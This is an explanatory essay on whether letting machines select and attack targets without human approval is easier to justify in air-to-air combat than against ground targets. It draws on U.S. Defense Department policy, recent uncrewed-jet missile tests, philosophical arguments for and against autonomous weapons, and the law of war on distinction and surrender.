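# Is autonomous engagement more defensible in air-to-air combat than against ground targets?

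## Autonomous engagement and the steps of an air attack

In an autonomous engagement, a machine selects and attacks a target without further human action once someone has activated it. Navies have relied on this for decades to shoot down incoming missiles at close range. Several countries are now testing uncrewed jets that carry air-to-air missiles, which raises the question of whether a force can justify giving machines more freedom against other aircraft than against targets on the ground.

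In one hypothetical case, an uncrewed wingman, which is a combat drone that flies with crewed fighters, holds a radar track 80 kilometres away. A track is a sensor system's record of one detected object, with its position, speed and supposed identity. This object has not been identified yet, and no pilot can see an aircraft at that range. In a second case, a ground-attack drone circles above a road with its camera on a truck that could be carrying shells or furniture. Either drone could fire without a human's approval if the people who sent it had allowed that. Would firing without approval be easier to defend in the first case than in the second?

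The answer depends partly on what the machine would take over, because human involvement in an attack can end at several points.

### The steps of an attack

An attack follows roughly the same steps in the air and on the ground, which soldiers call the kill chain: detect, track, identify, authorise, launch, guide, assess. In detection, the wingman's radar picks up an echo, and its software then joins that echo to later ones to form a track. Identification means finding out whether the track is an enemy fighter, a friendly one or an airliner, and beyond visual range it depends entirely on sensors and reports. Authorisation is the decision to attack this particular object. To launch, the drone has to get into a good position and release the missile at the right moment. Guidance steers the missile to the target. Assessment means checking whether the target went down and whether to fire again.

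An attack on the truck follows the same steps, usually over a shorter distance and with a camera instead of radar. One practical difference is that many ground-attack drones dive on the target and explode, so somebody else has to assess the result.

A machine could in principle replace the human at every one of these steps, and machines took over some of them long ago. Radars build tracks automatically, and nobody steers a modern air-to-air missile by hand. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon does not count as autonomous as long as a person selects its targets. The weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, alert an operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in at the end.

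So a human may keep the authorise step but have only the machine's own report to rely on. Suppose the wingman's software labels an airliner as a bomber, and a pilot approves the shot because of that label. The mistake occurs one step earlier, when the software classifies the aircraft without human involvement.

Much of the law of war also bears on authorisation. Distinction requires forces to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military gain. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to verify a target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. The law also prohibits attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture.

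These duties remain with people. Under the directive, those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must comply with the law of war. If the weapon will select its own targets, they must make their judgements in advance, when they decide where and when to activate it and what kind of object it may attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes human judgement over force in similar terms. It requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon, but not manual control of it.

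### Three degrees of autonomy

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets with no further input from an operator. Some autonomous weapons are supervised, meaning that a person watches and can stop an attack the machine has begun before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Much of the public debate uses different terms for the same scheme. A human "in the loop" selects the target, a human "on the loop" can halt the attack, and "out of the loop" means full autonomy.

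The wingman could fall under any of these headings without a change of radar or missile. If the pilot of a nearby fighter marks the track and orders the drone to attack it, the engagement is semi-autonomous, even though the drone then flies the intercept and chooses when to fire, and the missile guides itself. If the pilot orders the drone to patrol a block of sky and shoot down whatever meets certain criteria, the engagement is autonomous. If that pilot also has a live display and a way to call off the attack, the engagement is supervised for as long as the radio link holds.

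That link is a weak point. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that today's drones depend on a continuous connection to an operator, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. This is a large part of why forces want machines that can carry on alone. A supervised weapon may also lose its supervisor in the heaviest fighting, and it could then continue its attack unsupervised unless its designers have made it break off when the connection fails.

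The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as one model of tank or aircraft. A drone ordered to attack four particular fighters is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to attack any fighter of a given model is autonomous.

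A group of targets may split up before the weapon reaches it. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a ground case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. According to the article, it is doubtful that the human judgement behind the original order still covers such attacks. Fighters pose the same problem, probably in a worse form, because a flight of four can split up in seconds. The drone would then have to work out which radar tracks belong to the original four.

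A weapon's category depends on how it is used, so the same weapon can move from one category to another. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on every attack, which makes the Altius semi-autonomous in use. A force that wanted to remove the operator's final decision might need to change little in the drone itself.

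### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the 2023 directive, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Before development, these officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. They also check that the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Lawyers review the weapon separately.

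Several kinds of weapon escape this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons for the local defence of crewed bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft against sudden or massed attack, if they select only materiel (roughly, equipment) as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend drones already deployed on operations, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as a jammer might.

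The exemption for local defence fits the close-range guns and missiles on warships. Kathleen Hicks, who approved the directive as deputy secretary of defense, cited Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx gun as evidence that the Pentagon had used autonomous weapons for decades, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

An autonomous fighter would not be exempt from the review in the role people usually imagine for it, which is patrolling and choosing which aircraft to shoot down. A drone doing that is not semi-autonomous, and its job is not defence. Even a drone that normally waits for approval needs the review if it also has an autonomous mode.

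The defensive cases are less clear. A supervised wingman that shoots down a missile on its way to a crewed fighter seems to fit the exemption for local defence. Firing on the unidentified track at 80 kilometres does not, because the track has not attacked anyone and a shot at that distance is hard to describe as "local". The exemption for defending drones is looser, since it neither contains the word "local" nor requires an attack to be under way. A commander might therefore invoke it for a supervised wingman that fires on an enemy fighter closing in on a formation of drones. Whether the exemption applied would depend largely on whether a crewed fighter counts as materiel, a term the directive leaves to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

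None of these exemptions distinguishes between air and ground. They depend on whether the weapon defends or attacks, whether anyone supervises it and what it shoots at. Any such distinction in American policy would have to come from the more general requirement that every such weapon allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official American paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as a flexible word whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the operational context and the domain of warfare. An official could therefore argue that less human involvement is appropriate in the air, but the directive contains no such rule.

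The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, despite a number of news reports to the contrary. They must pass a senior review, which the deputy secretary of defense can waive in cases of "urgent military need". The Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver. It is hard for outsiders to judge how often the review has taken place. When DefenseScoop asked in 2023 whether any weapon had gone through it, the Pentagon did not say. As of March 2026, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them.

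### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year afterwards. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. It remains unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has since issued it or changed the definitions or exemptions. By law the secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of a change and explain the reasons for it.

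The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a senior review that weapons must pass twice could easily look like such a barrier. But it also requires that military AI be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A wingman whose radio link is jammed would meet that standard poorly, at least while the jamming lasted.

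A week after the memorandum, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) sent the defense secretary a letter about the dangers of haste. Ruben Gallego, a senator from Arizona, feared that weaker safeguards would lead to civilian harm and to friendly fire on American or allied forces. He also worried that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an accident, so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, both when the weapon acts autonomously and when a person acts on the recommendation of targeting software.

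Others want to broaden the directive. Bondar and Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also include the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to drones, because that software increasingly chooses the targets. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This matters particularly in air combat. If software on a command aircraft assigns one track to each of six wingmen, no wingman has selected its own target, so a rule that applies only to the drone that fires would not cover the autonomous selection of targets.

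### Three missile tests

Between November 2025 and July 2026, three different uncrewed jets fired medium-range air-to-air missiles in tests. Some of the published accounts give much more detail than others about the people involved.

The first test was on 30 November 2025, when the Kizilelma, a drone from the Turkish company Baykar, detected and tracked a jet-powered target by itself and shot it down with a Turkish Gokdogan missile guided by the drone's own radar, according to The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026), an article on the site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Who gave permission to fire is not public. The article plausibly guesses that it was a crew member in one of the F-16s flying alongside, because Baykar and the Turkish air force would have wanted tight control over a first attempt. Baykar says that the aircraft will eventually patrol and intercept autonomously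 in designated airspace, which the article suggests may mean zones where anything in the air is an allowable target.

A December test of Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone developed in Australia, had a clearer division of labour. The crew of an F/A-18F fighter detected, identified and tracked the target, a drone standing in for a fighter, and passed the data to the other aircraft. The Ghost Bat manoeuvred into position. An operator aboard an E-7A, a radar and command aircraft, then gave permission, and the Ghost Bat fired an American AIM-120 missile that hit the target. By the Pentagon's definitions, this was a semi-autonomous engagement. Aviation News' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Marks Breakthrough With First Autonomous Air-to-Air Engagement* calls it a "fully autonomous mission", but "autonomous" can only describe how the Ghost Bat flew and positioned itself.

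On 15 July 2026 the US Air Force announced that Anduril's YFQ-44A had launched an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. The aircraft is a contender in the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft programme for uncrewed wingmen. Aviation Today reports that human operators in that programme remain responsible for authorising force, while the aircraft should manoeuvre independently and coordinate with crewed fighters. It does not report who found the target, who permitted the shot or which steps the aircraft carried out alone. A human probably approved the shot, but this inference rests on the general policy, not on an account of the launch.

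None of the three is a confirmed case of autonomous engagement. The Turkish and Australian tests also did not test the hardest part of the 80-kilometre problem, which is establishing that the target is not an airliner, because the organisers had sent up the target themselves.

Autonomy has gone further in attacks on ground targets, and it has been used in war. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, say that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia has come closest, but they later describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. An older possible example is Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radars by itself. It arguably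 meets the definition of an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon wrote some twenty years later.

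## The argument for delegating more in the air

American policy contains no rule that gives machines more freedom against aircraft than against ground targets, so anyone who wants one has to argue for it. The clearest argument comes from the philosopher Maciek Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*. He pictures uncrewed fighters that attack other aircraft inside a designated combat zone and nowhere else. His reasoning has four steps:

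1. Civil aircraft may not enter the zone.
2. Every aircraft in the zone is therefore military, whether friendly or hostile.
3. The crew of a modern combat aircraft cannot surrender, especially beyond visual range. They can leave the fight only by bailing out.
4. An attack on a non-friendly aircraft in the zone therefore wrongs nobody aboard it.

Zając sees no conceivable reason to expect violations of the law of war as long as the machine stays inside the zone and attacks only aircraft. It might attack outside the zone, through a malfunction or because a commander sent it there. He accepts that this would probably be wrong, but points out that the same is true of any weapon used improperly.

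The same steps fail for the truck in the earlier example. The road is open to civilians, the truck may be carrying furniture, and the driver can stop and climb out with raised hands.

### What one example can prove

Zając aims only to refute the claim that every possible autonomous weapon must break the law of war. He says most people who want to ban these weapons believe this, and think philosophers can establish it from the concept of an autonomous weapon alone. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim, and he chose one from air combat because of its military importance. He also thinks that supporters of a ban overlook such cases because they concentrate on counterinsurgency, where fighters and civilians mix.

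The refutation works if a zone like the one Zając imagines is possible. But it shows only that some autonomous weapon could be lawful somewhere, not that a particular air force may let its wingman fire without approval, and Zając does not claim more. He puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a particular model. He asks for tests that reproduce the environment and manner of use, and he suspects that many designs will fail them, especially those that rely on machine learning. Every design may fail for a time, and he expects manufacturers and armed forces to press for lower standards if that happens.

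The example also does not show that the air is special, because a similar example could use tanks in an uninhabited desert. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who wants a ban, concedes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that machines could probably tell military from civilian objects in certain restricted settings. He lists air-to-air combat together with anti-submarine warfare and attacks on enemy artillery and air defences. Tanks and self-propelled guns also qualify, because their shapes and their radar and infrared signatures differ from those of cars and trucks. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, who favour regulation over a ban, give a similar list in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016): combat in the air, underwater, in space and on nearly uninhabited land.

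Both lists apply in the air and on the ground, because they depend on how many civilians are nearby and how closely those civilians resemble the target. Autonomous engagement may well be more defensible in the air on average, but an autonomous wingman near a busy airline route could easily be harder to defend than a ground weapon in an empty desert.

### Which premises need testing

Zając writes that the closed zone contains no non-combatants "by definition". If "closed" means that no civil aircraft is inside, his conclusion about civilians follows, but a commander still has to find out whether the actual zone meets that definition. If "closed" means that an authority has prohibited civil flights, the conclusion does not follow, because an airliner may enter by mistake or because its operator ignored the warning. Only the record of real closures can show how often that happens.

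The zone also contains friendly aircraft, so the word "non-friendly" depends on another factual assumption, that the machine can tell them apart from the enemy's. The four steps include no method for doing this. Shooting down an ally by mistake may not violate the law of war, but it would count heavily against the weapon. Not everyone aboard a military aircraft is a combatant, since a transport may be carrying wounded soldiers or civilian evacuees. The argument also leaves out people on the ground, although there can be a city beneath a zone without airliners.

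The premise about surrender is partly legal and partly factual. Zając allows in a footnote that a passenger or transport aircraft might surrender by radio once fighters have intercepted it, but he denies that this is practicable in long-range combat between modern jets. Sparrow, discussing surrender more generally, thinks that confining a machine to a small area does not help it recognise enemies who have given up or are too badly damaged to fight. A "surrender beacon", a device signalling that its carrier had stopped fighting, might be more workable for ships and aircraft than for individual soldiers. But a ship that has lost its guns can look the same on radar as one that still has them, and a crippled aircraft could pose a similar problem.

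Zając's premise is stronger as a comparison between the machine and a pilot. If a pilot could not recognise a surrender 80 kilometres away either, replacing the pilot with a machine takes no protection away from the enemy crew. Replacing an infantryman who can see raised hands might remove that protection.

A comparison by James Hurley, an instructor pilot on the F-15 fighter, gives air combat a less clear advantage. *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (Hurley, 2026) lists what the people directing an AI-enabled aircraft must consider in each kind of mission. For ground attacks, the list includes the approach route, harm to civilians, timing, weather and the loss of satellite navigation. In air combat, the main factors are where the friendly and enemy forces are, how their formations look, and whether the identification criteria have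 been met. Hurley says the ethical and operational demands differ substantially, but doesn't call either set easier. Civilian harm appears only on the ground list, but identification is central to the air list, and a mistake in identification could lead to an attack on a civil aircraft.

### Comparing the machine with human crews

Simpson and Müller offer a way to get from "possible" to "permissible". They start from what they call a tolerance level, meaning how reliable an engineered system has to be. Nobody builds a bridge to survive every conceivable flood, and they argue that a weapon need not be perfect either. What matters is the risk to civilians on the enemy's side. Let *r*₁ be a civilian's risk of wrongful death when only humans fight, and *r*₂ the risk when the force includes autonomous weapons. The weapons must satisfy two conditions:

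- *r*₂ must be lower than *r*₁;
- *r*₂ must be as low as the technology allows.

The reasoning is that civilians who never consented to the new weapon can still reasonably accept it if it makes each of them safer, even if the attacking side's soldiers gain more because they no longer risk their lives. Simpson and Müller think air-to-air combat is among the most obvious settings in which a machine would meet this standard, since civilians are rarely there or are easy to identify.

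A nearly empty sky lowers *r*₁ as well as *r*₂, however, so the machine has to beat a human record that may already be very good. Suppose, for illustration, that crewed fighters wrongly attack a civil aircraft once in 10,000 engagements. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine does better, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a single such error. They could run fewer trials if they tested only the difficult cases, but then they would have to know how often those cases occur in war. The human record may be much worse on the ground. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued from the attitudes and conduct of American soldiers in Iraq that people are quite bad at fighting ethically, which would leave a machine more room to improve on them.

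Sparrow rejects the comparison with human soldiers. He argues that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because other soldiers kill three. Likewise, it is wrong to send out a machine that one expects to attack civilians sometimes, even if it does so less often than people would. A sky empty of civilians helps more in meeting this standard than the comparative one, because a commander might reasonably expect no unlawful attacks at all. But that expectation depends on whether the sky really is empty.

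### Speed and lost links

Sparrow also sets out the military case for autonomy. In air-to-air combat especially, crews may have to combine information from several sources and decide within seconds, and in future perhaps only machines will react fast enough to survive. Michael Byrnes, an early advocate of uncrewed fighters, relies on the fighter pilot John Boyd's description of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side wins. He says in The Week's *This laser-armed drone could blow fighter jets out of the sky* that machines will do every step better. Kreuzer disputed Byrnes's forecast in 2015, arguing that economic, political, legal and organisational obstacles would remain even after engineers had solved the technical ones.

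David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, adds a humanitarian reason in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2024). He argues that the side with the faster kill chain reaches its objectives sooner, which shortens the war and saves lives on both sides. This assumes that the faster side wins quickly, but if both sides have fast machines, the war may not be any shorter.

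Time pressure also varies between air battles. A missile that averages one kilometre per second takes 80 seconds to reach a target 80 kilometres away, or less if the target is flying towards it. A pilot who already has the track on a display could approve or refuse the shot in a fraction of that time. Waiting is still a disadvantage, because whoever fires first may force the other side to turn away. A pilot with six wingmen could also receive several requests at once, which would slow each decision. But the argument from speed is strongest in a dogfight or against an incoming missile, and weaker for a long-range shot at an unidentified track, which is the shot that most needs closed airspace as a justification.

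Systems like the YFQ-44A respond in milliseconds, which could be decisive, according to an op-ed in the Daily Sabah. Yet uncrewed wingmen can also reduce the pressure on pilots to decide quickly. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) says the designers of the YFQ-44A, also known as Fury, intend it to draw fire and extend the range of the sensors, giving pilots extra seconds to decide.

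Jamming is another reason to let aircraft engage without human permission. Sparrow notes that remotely piloted aircraft send huge amounts of data through satellites, which an enemy would probably attack early in a major war. Stuff's *AI controlled fighter jets may be closer* (2025) describes two solutions, keeping a pilot on board or letting the aircraft fight on alone when it loses contact. T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, favours autonomy in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*. Autonomy removes the need for a radio link, and he also considers it the only practical way to use thousands of drones at once.

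Hammes's main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where each side jams the other's drones and the Ukrainians are adding autonomy in response. Many of those drones attack ground targets, so if jamming justifies autonomous engagement, it does so against ground targets too. The argument from jamming might even be weaker in the air, since an uncrewed wingman can fly close to a crewed fighter and use a short link that is probably harder to jam than a satellite connection. The pilot can also approve particular targets before the link fails.

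One compromise would let the machine handle clear cases and refer doubtful ones to a human. Sparrow objects that this sacrifices the gains in speed and independence, and that a machine which cannot judge ethical questions cannot reliably recognise the hard ones. His second objection is more convincing for judging proportionality than for identifying targets. Hurley wants AI-enabled aircraft to report a confidence level for what their sensors show, and a low figure could trigger a question to the pilot. That would help only if the figures were accurate, because an airliner misidentified with high confidence would not be referred to the pilot.

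Zając points out that the law of war already balances military need against humanitarian concerns, so a force cannot invoke that need again to excuse unlawful attacks. He weighs military advantage only against objections from outside that law. The need for speed and the risk of jamming might therefore outweigh a concern about dignity, but they cannot make up for poor target identification.

### Existing automation and uncrewed targets

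Beyond visual range, pilots already rely on computers to identify contacts from sensor data. Sparrow observes that existing identification systems can reliably separate military from civilian objects in restricted settings. Deptula expects automatic target recognition to reduce human error, because software does not suffer from stress, hunger or lack of sleep. If the pilot merely endorses the computer's answer, removing the pilot seems to make little difference. Hurley describes the cockpit similarly but concludes that the wingman may supply data that help to identify a contact, while only people declare it hostile and clear the shot. The choice between these views depends on how often people catch the computer's mistakes.

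Deptula also points to the thousands of air-to-air missiles that already home in on their targets by themselves, among them the American AIM-120, the Russian AA-12 and the Chinese PL-12 and PL-15. This is a weak precedent for autonomous engagement, because a pilot has chosen the target. Hammes offers a closer one, noting that modern air-to-air missiles can lock on to a target after launch. Neither example supports delegating more in the air than against ground targets, though, because Deptula's list also includes the Javelin, which guides itself to tanks, and Hammes's includes the Harpy, which attacks ground radars.

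Targets with nobody aboard are a better argument for delegation. If a machine shoots down a one-way attack drone, no crew dies, and there is nobody aboard who could surrender. American policy already reflects this to some extent, because its exemptions for supervised defence cover only weapons that select materiel as targets. Uncrewed targets will become more common as air forces buy more drones.

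However, the shooter has to know that the aircraft is uncrewed. The Alioth Foundation says in an article on uncrewed wingmen that an enemy may find it very hard to distinguish them from the crewed aircraft they accompany, and will have to spread its defences as a result. Air forces benefit from this confusion, so they have little reason to clear it up. The argument applies well to engaging a slow attack drone with a distinctive shape, but poorly to engaging a fast jet in a mixed formation.

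### Dignity and responsibility

Some objections would remain even if the machine never misidentified anything. Sparrow bases his own case for a ban on one of them, which he takes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel argued in 1972 that whatever people do to each other in war, they must treat each other as people. When a machine picks the target, Sparrow says, in some sense nobody has decided that this human being should die.

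Sparrow sees a problem with this. If the machine is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the victim and the officer who sent it. But an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom it will kill either. Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. He thinks most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. What counts as respect depends partly on such shared feelings, as it does in the treatment of corpses.

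Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. Soldiers no longer regard artillery as disrespectful, and they may stop seeing robots that way as they become familiar. Sparrow concedes that this could happen if the campaign for a ban fails. Zając asks which duty towards enemy combatants a lawful attack by a machine would breach, and finds no clear answer in the literature. Hammes argues that being killed by a tired, angry or prejudiced soldier is no more dignified than being killed by a machine.

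Nagel's version of the objection seems weaker in long-range air combat. A pilot who fires at 80 kilometres sees a symbol on a screen, so there is little personal contact for a machine to remove. The typical drone operator, by contrast, often watches a target for many minutes or hours, according to the Dakota Digital Academy's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*. But an artillery crew does not see its victims either, so the relevant factor is distance. The version that appeals to convention gives no obvious reason to treat a bomber crew differently from a tank crew. Both versions lose their force when the target is a drone with nobody aboard.

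Responsibility is a separate problem. Simpson and Müller discuss a 2007 argument by Sparrow in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers on the ground who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. It is hard to say whom a court should try, because the designers built the machine to act in ways they could not predict, the commander did not order this attack, and nobody can punish a machine. Simpson and Müller answer with the case of child soldiers, who make some decisions of their own, but the adults who arm them and send them out are responsible for the killings. Hammes argues more simply that a person has to activate every autonomous weapon and that the ordinary responsibility of operators and commanders still applies.

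Simpson and Müller accept that a smaller gap remains. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, people may die without anyone being to blame. The same could be true of a weapon that met a proper standard of reliability and still killed civilians. Such failures might be rarer in the air than on the ground, but one could destroy an airliner with several hundred people aboard. A government would be unlikely to tell the families that the weapon had met its standard and nobody was at fault.

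Air forces have a well-documented chain of command, which should help an investigator. Hurley describes how commanders set the aims of an operation and planners turn them into rules of engagement and special instructions for the crews. He insists that responsibility stays with people, but he worries about which people will feel it. A pilot who did not choose the target may still suffer moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow events contrary to a person's deepest beliefs. He proposes that planners keep certain decisions for themselves and state exactly what the machine may do, a remedy that would also be useful in ground attack.

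### Escalation and the spread of permission

Simpson and Müller leave one serious objection open: weapons that spare their owner's soldiers may make war too easy to start. Sparrow shares the worry and expects governments to use uncrewed aircraft more aggressively in peacetime because no pilot's life is at stake. He adds that the same is true of remotely piloted weapons. Deptula acknowledges a risk of arms races and unstable crises, but he doubts that treaties would help and prefers deterrence and confidence-building measures. The strategic objection Zając takes most seriously is that an autonomous weapon might attack a country's nuclear forces, by design or by accident. He thinks this could justify restrictions on certain types of weapon but not a general ban.

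Escalation is probably a bigger concern in the air than on the ground. Rival air forces meet in international airspace in peacetime, where a single wrong shot could start a crisis, whereas armies mostly stay on their own side of a border. Some bombers can carry nuclear weapons, and a radar track does not show whether a particular bomber is carrying them. Confining autonomous engagement to a declared combat zone would remove much of the peacetime danger, since the fighting would already have begun, but not the nuclear danger. Shooting down a drone might provoke less anger than killing a crew, but that helps only if the machine can tell a drone from a crewed aircraft.

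An exception for air combat might also spread to other kinds of combat. Hammes says that many loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, are "essentially a software upgrade away from autonomy". *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers*, published by the JAG Corps, the Air Force's legal branch, predicts that competition will push military leaders to let weapons decide with less and less human input. Stuff expects a war against an enemy with fully autonomous weapons to erode Western restraint.

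Arguments for autonomy spread from one use to another in much the same way. Simpson and Müller move from air-to-air combat to machines that patrol areas where Islamic State operates and attack pick-up trucks that have mounted guns. Hammes cites sea mines, torpedoes and air-to-air missiles to show that autonomous drones would be nothing new. The aircraft may also change roles. In *Automating the right stuff* (2014), Jason DeSon expects a "robot pilot" to take over both of a fighter pilot's main jobs, fighting other aircraft and attacking targets on the ground.

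This objection concerns exceptions, so the emptiness of the sky doesn't weaken it. A better answer would be to tie the permission to the type of missile instead of the aircraft or its software. Air-to-air missiles are of little use against a truck, so a rule that allowed autonomous engagement only with them, inside a specified zone, would be harder to extend to ground targets, though governments could still write a looser rule later.

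DeSon fears that the influence could run in the opposite direction. Drone warfare has arguably already raised expectations of precision, and he thinks robot pilots could raise them further, until the law tolerated no civilian harm and human pilots could no longer comply. An exception meant to give machines more freedom in the air could then restrict the human crews flying beside them.

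## Why ground targets are harder, and which are not

A camera can identify a truck within a second, but that isn't enough to justify an attack, because a truck is a lawful target only if it serves a military purpose, such as carrying shells. A fighter has no comparable civilian use. Much of the belief that ground attack is harder comes from this difference, although some ground targets are as clearly military as a fighter and some aircraft are less clearly so.

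### Objects that are military by nature or by use

The main treaty on targeting, the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for attacking an object. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

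Tanks and fighters meet the first condition by nature. A bridge may meet it through its location, and a hotel through its purpose if an army is about to move in. The truck can meet it only through its use, which may change within hours. Recognising a tank therefore provides most of the information needed to decide whether it is a military objective, while recognising a truck provides hardly any. This is one reason the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

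The war in Ukraine has made it harder to judge which vehicles are lawful targets. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) notes that both armies lack equipment and use civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and even mount assaults. One van may be full of ammunition and an identical one full of wounded soldiers, whom the law protects. A machine could tell them apart only if it had observed the loading or had data on where each van came from.

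Aircraft seldom raise this problem, since few air forces fight in civil aircraft. But a government can charter an airliner to carry troops, and both sides in Ukraine have armed hobby drones. So a machine may also have to judge aircraft close to the ground by how they are used.

Objects that are military by nature can also be unlawful targets. Sparrow cites decommissioned tanks that children climb on in playgrounds, and neutral troops or peacekeepers in a war zone. A neutral country's fighter poses the same problem in the air. A machine could identify any of these correctly and still be wrong to attack it.

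### People who are fighting, surrendering or wounded

A machine that targets people on foot has to do more than detect weapons because, as Sparrow points out, men in many war zones carry guns as a matter of honour. He also gives the examples of telling an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and in 2016 he called machine perception one of the hard problems of engineering. Recognition has improved since then, and Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, maintains that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform.

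Where fighters don't wear uniforms, Wood would often have both soldiers and machines hold their fire until someone commits a hostile act. He admits that some ways of joining a fight are hard to see, such as keeping lookout, directing mortar fire by telephone, carrying supplies or burying a bomb. A machine set to be cautious would treat these people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking part. That would protect bystanders but make the machine much less useful against guerrillas, so commanders would be tempted to relax the setting.

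Surrender may be easier to recognise than intentions in general. Wood stresses that the law protects those who clearly express their wish to surrender, so nobody has to guess their intentions. He thinks machines can reliably recognise visible signs such as raised hands and discarded weapons. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an American reconnaissance drone by waving white cloth at it, which worked because sailors were watching the video. An armed drone with nobody watching its video would have to recognise the gesture, hold its fire and then summon somebody to take the prisoners.

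The rules on wounded soldiers depend on what the attacker could reasonably know. Wood compares infantrymen clearing a trench, who can see and hear that a man is helpless, with a helicopter crew supporting them from above. The crew has less information, so its legal duty is less demanding. As with surrender, this makes little difference in long-range air combat, where a pilot would know no more than a machine. But it makes small ground-attack drones harder to defend, because a drone hovering 20 metres from a trench has a view more like the infantrymen's, and its users can hardly claim not to know what its camera shows.

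### Bystanders, blast and camouflage

Against ground targets, the machine must also detect the people it should not attack. Sparrow points out that it must be able to count unarmed people, including children, to estimate the harm to civilians from hitting an armed man beside them. It would then have to weigh that harm against the value of the target, other ways of attacking it and the chance of a better opportunity later. A commander can make some of these judgements in advance, but not if the number of people in the street changes every few minutes.

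Walls make it harder to count the people an attack might harm, because a camera cannot show who is in the next room and an explosion can bring down a house that nobody aimed at. The warhead of a Tomahawk cruise missile weighs about 450 kilograms. The warhead of an AIM-120 air-to-air missile weighs about 20 kilograms and normally explodes far from anyone except the target's crew. The wreckage and any bombs the aircraft was carrying can still hit people on the ground, but over sea or desert the attacker can often ignore this risk.

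Both domains have decoys. Armies put out inflatable tanks and wooden rocket launchers, and air forces launch small drones that look like full-sized aircraft on radar. A shot at a decoy usually just wastes a missile, but a strike on a decoy tank beside a farmhouse can kill civilians.

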